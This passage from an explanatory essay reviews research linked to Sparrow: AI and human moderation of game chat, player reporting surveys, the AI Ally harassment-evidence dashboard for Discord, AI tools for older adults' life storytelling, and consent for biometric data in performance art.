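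Part of this case is now out of date. The author thought that AI able to make such judgements reliably might be decades away, and described existing systems as little more than swear-word detectors. Language models can now analyse a whole conversation, which gives them a much better chance of identifying who started it, and Romhányi credits newer methods with identifying harm precisely and in context. But Romhányi also reports that players keep finding new ways to evade detection and that innocent jokes still lead to penalties. The objection about money applies however good the software is, because a company can use even a very good system as a reason to cut the staff who would hear appeals.

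The opposing case rests on the volume of content to be moderated. The ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, says games companies' safety teams are overburdened and under-resourced, with text, audio and even custom game modes to check. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) considers human moderators the best judges of difficult cases, but recommends that software handle routine ones so that people can concentrate on borderline decisions.

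Suppose a large game receives 100,000 reports a day and a moderator needs two minutes for each. Reading them all would take more than 3,300 hours, or over 400 people working eight-hour shifts. If software decided every case and got 2% wrong, it would make 2,000 mistakes a day. If it passed the most doubtful 5% to people, about 21 moderators could review them. These figures are invented, but they show why both sides are partly right and why so many people recommend combining software with human moderators.

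In a mixed system, software refers only low-confidence cases to people, so nobody reviews a high-confidence mistake unless the player appeals. This makes Holland and colleagues' finding more important, because a player can't write a useful appeal without knowing the evidence. Another option is to have people check every penalty. Netflix says in *Games Moderation Appeals* that human moderators review reports and that it does not rely solely on automated systems to punish players. Manual review is easier for an operator with fewer reports.

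### What players want from reporting

Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026), of the University of British Columbia, surveyed 98 players and interviewed 19 to study the people who make the reports in *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*. They had no part in GAIM, so their study is a useful test of its findings.

The study supports the complaint about transparency. Respondents were asked whether they would want to know why a player they had reported went unpunished, and their agreement averaged 3.79 on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral. One interviewee who received no notification after a report felt that the company was not taking it seriously. Another suspected that developers keep their rules vague so that they can defend any decision, which is close to Sparrow and colleagues' "unscrupulous governor". Players who report others therefore need information as well as those who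 are banned, but their need is harder to meet because a full explanation would disclose another player's record.

Survey respondents were less negative than the GAIM interviewees. Their average satisfaction with the outcomes of reports was 3.39, slightly above neutral, and they were fairly willing to keep reporting even when the results disappointed them (3.93). Long interviews about AI moderation may bring out frustrations that matter less to players from day to day. Yin and colleagues recruited respondents with experience of reporting systems and did not run statistical tests on the answers, so small differences between these averages mean little.

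The interviewees mostly agreed with GAIM's about who should decide. They generally trusted people more than AI, because a person can consider the state of the match and what a player intended. But one pointed out that humans make errors too, and another doubted that any staff could review more than 100,000 reports a day. *It depends on where AI is used* (2026), a study of players' attitudes to several uses of AI in games, found similarly mixed views. Its participants valued AI for reviewing reports quickly and consistently, but they worried about mistakes and bias and wanted humans involved. Some also found its responses robotic or insincere.

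Yin and colleagues' findings fit less well with *Beyond the Enforcer*. Holding offenders accountable was a strong motive for reporting, with an average of 4.36, and some interviewees admitted reporting people for revenge or because they had lost. Players with those motives may not be satisfied with an AI that teaches or tidies up. Yet making the game better for everyone was an even stronger motive, at 4.59, and several interviewees doubted that punishment changes anyone, though one of them could not think of an alternative.

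## AI tools for people facing harassment and for older storytellers

Sparrow's project AI Ally is a tool to help players report abuse, which requires them to find the messages, save them and work out where to send them. It serves the person receiving the abuse, whereas the moderation systems in the GAIM studies serve the company that runs the game. AI Ally also covers social media and is intended for girls, women and gender-diverse people aged 14 to 25 in Australia.

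The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, paid for the project. Its *Preventing Tech-based Abuse of Women Grants Program* page lists the grant as A$243,017.40, the smallest of six in the first round. Sparrow ran the project with Oliveira and Butt, in partnership with Girl Geek Academy, which encourages women to work in technology. In the funded plan, the software would act as an upstander in real time, detecting abuse, supporting the victim, challenging the abuser and linking users to human moderators. Possibly because of the answers to its survey, the team instead built a private dashboard that collects evidence and lets the user decide what to do next.

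### What the survey respondents reported

*The AI Ally Project* (Jovic, Galwey and colleagues, 2025) reports on an online survey that received 232 responses between May and August 2024. Of the respondents, 44% said they "often" or "always" encountered gendered harassment on at least one social media platform. The most common forms were sexist comments (81%) and sexual harassment (63%). Some respondents also reported image-based abuse and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos made with AI.

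The team recruited people who had experienced or witnessed harassment, so the 44% does not estimate how many young Australian women regularly face it. Recruitment ran through social media, advocacy groups, educational networks and the project's advisory board. Followers of advocacy groups may be more likely than others to recognise harassment, which would raise the figure. People who had left social media because of abuse were harder to reach, which may have lowered it. Because the figure covers harassment on "at least one platform", it also includes respondents who faced it on only one of the several platforms they used.

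The University of Melbourne's November 2024 press release, *AI cyberbullying detector developed to combat online abuse*, does not describe how the team chose its respondents. Jovic and colleagues cite a broader survey by the charity Plan International of more than 14,000 girls in 32 countries. Over half of the girls, and 65% of those in Australia, had experienced online harassment.

Most respondents to the AI Ally survey dealt with harassment themselves, by blocking or unfriending the harasser (74%) or ignoring the abuse (56%). Fewer had filed a report (46%) or talked to someone about it (45%). Witnesses stayed out of it because they feared for their safety (52%), thought they might become the next target (47%), weren't sure what was going on between the people involved (45%) or worried about making things worse (44%). *AI Ally*, a project poster by Butt, Sparrow and colleagues, quotes one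 respondent who wrote, "If I comment, I would be attacked too".

These fears are a reason not to build software that confronts abusers, because an abuser might retaliate against the person using it. The respondents also ranked possible functions for the tool. According to the poster, they most wanted it to document harassment, followed by reporting it to platform moderators and contacting eSafety.

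It is less clear why so many people didn't report. Jovic and colleagues say that the reasons were not always apparent and that a few respondents doubted platforms would act. Galwey and colleagues say more strongly that respondents largely saw reporting mechanisms as ineffective. The press release instead emphasises the labour of gathering evidence. The reason matters because a dashboard can help people who give up because compiling evidence is hard, but may change little for those who give up because nobody acts on reports. One respondent said Facebook had decided that an incident of gender-based harassment did not break its guidelines, and better records would not necessarily have changed that decision.

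### From personas to a dashboard

The team turned the survey data into five user personas, which are fictional people representing common needs and habits among the intended users. Each persona includes a description of their online activities, an incident of harassment, and a scenario in which they use the tool. A developer can then ask whether a planned feature would help that person at that moment. However, developers can't check with a persona whether they have understood its needs correctly, as they could with a real user.

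The team describes AI Ally as co-designed and follows feminist participatory action research, in which the people affected by a problem help to shape the research and the change it seeks. But up to early 2025, the respondents' documented role was to answer questions and rank functions that the researchers had proposed. Direct work on the tool was due to follow in evaluations and a hackathon, an event where people build and test prototypes together.

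The dashboard, which the team calls TABBI, is optional. It works in four steps:

1. A Discord user switches the tool on, and it starts to record her conversations there.
2. It checks messages for abuse and flags any that seem harmful.
3. It explains why it flagged a message and saves the text, the sender's details and the time.
4. The user decides what to do. She can filter or flag messages, block the sender, download a report for the platform or eSafety, or do nothing.

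For the detection step, the team used Perspective, a Google service that scores text for qualities such as toxicity, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Jovic and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble with sarcasm, indirect threats and abuse that depends on context. Suppose Mia has told a former boyfriend to leave her alone, and he writes "nice jacket today". A system that scores the message by itself would treat it as a compliment, even though it gives Mia reason to think he is following her. The team planned to add analysis of whole conversations, which should help with cases like this.

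Mistakes have different consequences here than in automated moderation. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that misclassification by moderation systems affects Black people and trans people, among others. In AI Ally, a false alarm doesn't get anyone banned, and the user can dismiss it. A missed threat is more serious, because if Mia relies on the automatic log, her report may leave out the message that frightened her most.

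Recording everything also creates a privacy problem. A conversation on Discord includes other people, and a friend who confides in Mia hasn't necessarily agreed to let software store and analyse the message. Sparrow herself recommended in GAIM that companies collect no more data than they need. The log could be dangerous if an abusive partner gained access to it.

At the last clearly documented stage, in early 2025, the team was testing a prototype on Discord. *AI Ally*, a summary from ANROWS, Australia's national research organisation for women's safety, gives June 2025 as the expected completion date. The poster's timeline runs through user testing and a hackathon to a public release. But the University of Melbourne's grant record, also titled *AI Ally*, lists the project as active with funding from 2023 to 2026, and a university page that cites work from November 2026 still describes the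 tool as in co-design. None of these sources contains trial results, so there is no published measure of how much abuse the dashboard catches, how often it raises false alarms or whether its reports lead platforms to act.

### User control and the age ban

In September 2024, Sparrow, Oliveira and Butt argued for this kind of tool in The Conversation. They wrote that AI can make online spaces safer if it is transparent and leaves users in control, and that an age ban on social media does not fix the design of the platforms.

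Giving users control is a sensible response to unreliable detection. Sparrow said in the press release that AI moderation often misreads people and wrongly accuses them, and a tool that only advises the user avoids punishing anyone by mistake. However, the person being harassed still has to install the tool, read the abuse again, choose a response and send the report, while the harasser and the platform need do nothing until the report arrives. If such tools became common, moderators might also start to expect a complete file and take less notice of a frightened teenager who doesn't have one.

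Butt answers, also in the press release, that AI Ally reduces the burden of complicated reporting processes. It probably does compared with taking screenshots by hand, but not compared with a platform that prevents the abuse. The eSafety Commissioner, the regulator that funded AI Ally, also expects more from industry. In the foreword to the regulator's *Safety by Design technology-facilitated gender-based violence industry guide* (2024), the commissioner says that too many design choices fail to consider the safety and rights of women and girls.

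Another option is to ask the people who send abuse to do some of the work. Twitter tried prompting users to reconsider messages that looked offensive. Warner and colleagues cite an evaluation in which, over a short period, people deleted 9% of these messages and revised 22%. Warner's team also ran design workshops with 18 people, including moderators and people who regretted abusive messages they had sent. One concern from the workshops was that determined abusers might treat a toxicity warning as a sign of success or turn it into a game. Prompts may therefore work best on people who lose their temper. Targets of persistent harassers would still need evidence, and a tool like AI Ally has the most to offer there.

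A notice is also not enough to make an AI tool transparent. *Resisting Humanization* (2026) describes Little Window, a chatbot from Chayn, an organisation that supports survivors of gender-based violence. The chatbot carried notices that it was not human, but Chayn's staff found from the chat logs that many distressed users thought they were talking to a person. Chayn took it offline in April 2020. Its 2025 tool, Survivor AI, helps people request the removal of intimate images posted without their consent, and has no chatbot. AI Ally's dashboard seems closer to Survivor AI's design, so users should be less likely to mistake it for a person, but they could still assume a conversation is safe because the tool hasn't flagged it.

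Australia's parliament passed the age ban two months after the article, and since December 2025 the platforms it covers have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Sparrow and her colleagues are right that the ban doesn't fix platform design. It changes who may have an account, but not how a platform treats a 19-year-old who reports threats. Most of AI Ally's intended users are too old for the ban to protect them.

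But a ban can be worthwhile without fixing the platforms. It may spare the youngest users some harm while companies are slow to change, which the commissioner complains about in the foreword. It also places the legal duty on companies, whereas with AI Ally a 14-year-old has to manage her own protection. This defence depends on how many children stay off the platforms and whether harassment follows them to services outside the ban. Children who evade the ban may also be reluctant to report abuse, because they would have to admit to having an account. The article's point about design is therefore a good reason not to rely on a ban alone.

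### AI and older people's life stories

Sparrow's work with older adults also concerns how much people should leave to software. The TALES project studies life storytelling, in which people record and share memories of the people, places and events that mattered to them. According to the University of Melbourne's *TALES (Technology, Ageing, Life Experiences and Stories)*, the team plans to examine how older adults tell their stories now, design new forms of storytelling with them, and evaluate whether these forms help people connect with others. The new forms could use augmented and virtual reality, AI, and games that combine physical and digital parts.

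Two of the project's papers deal with AI. The first, *The Emerging Role of AI in Life Storytelling for Older Adults*, by Schmidt, Zhao, Sparrow and colleagues (2025), is a systematic review of commercial apps. In a systematic review, researchers set rules in advance for what to include and examine every item in the same way. They can use this method to learn what companies offer older storytellers, but not whether people enjoy the apps or keep using them.

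The second paper, *Automation vs. Authenticity*, by Zhao, Sparrow and colleagues (2026), is about the values and worries that arise when people use AI tools in life storytelling. The TALES page lists both papers but not their findings. Older people in the project's early workshops were both enthusiastic and hesitant, according to the Australian Research Council's *How digital storytelling is helping older Australian’s feel seen*. The team sees promise in generative AI but also raises questions about privacy, creativity and autonomy.

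Automation can conflict with authenticity when an AI tool helps an older person tell a story. Suppose Frank, who is 84, records a rambling account of his first job on the docks. The tool can turn it into two clear pages that his grandchildren will read, but it may also remove the dockside slang, put events in an order Frank didn't choose, or invent a plausible detail about the weather. If arthritis keeps him from typing, the tool may still be his only way to produce a written story. A carefully designed tool could keep the recording next to the text and let Frank approve each change, although he would then have to do some of the work it was meant to save him.

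An outside study gives a reason for caution about older adults' demand for AI storytelling tools. In *Argumentation-Based Person-Tailored Storytelling for Older Adults* (2026), 55 older adults each chose one of five fictional personas that they considered fairly similar to themselves, then rated eight AI-generated stories based on personas. Their average rating for relevance was 2.62 out of 5, and only nine people (16.4%) said they would use something similar in future. Nobody received a story about their own life, so the study didn't test life storytelling. People may care much more about a story that starts from their own memories.

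### Consent and bodily data in performance

Unlike a recorded memory, which a person chooses to tell, a heartbeat can reveal fear or excitement that the person would have kept private. In *Heart and Soul*, Sparrow, Galwey and colleagues (2024) studied artists who use such biometric data (measurements of a person's body or behaviour). In the installation *E.E.G. Kiss*, for example, pairs of visitors kissed while headsets recorded their brain activity, which software turned into light, video and music.

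The researchers screened 834 sources and analysed 106, dating from 1990 to 2023. Body movement was the most common kind of data (50 sources), followed by heart rate (38). Artists used the data to connect performers with audiences, let people interact with a work and evaluate performances. Few sources discussed the ethics of collecting it in any depth. The artists may still have considered the issue, since a paper about a new instrument may not mention that its maker asked a dancer for permission.

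Consent is difficult here because the person giving it may not know what the data could reveal. Someone who agrees to let their heartbeat control the lights may not have agreed to let an equipment company keep the recording or others draw conclusions about their health. Asking for detailed consent in the middle of a show could also ruin it. Some artists make audiences uncomfortable on purpose, for instance to criticise surveillance. Sparrow and colleagues therefore offer artists and researchers a framework for considering privacy, autonomy and artistic merit while they plan a work, without committing them to one moral theory.
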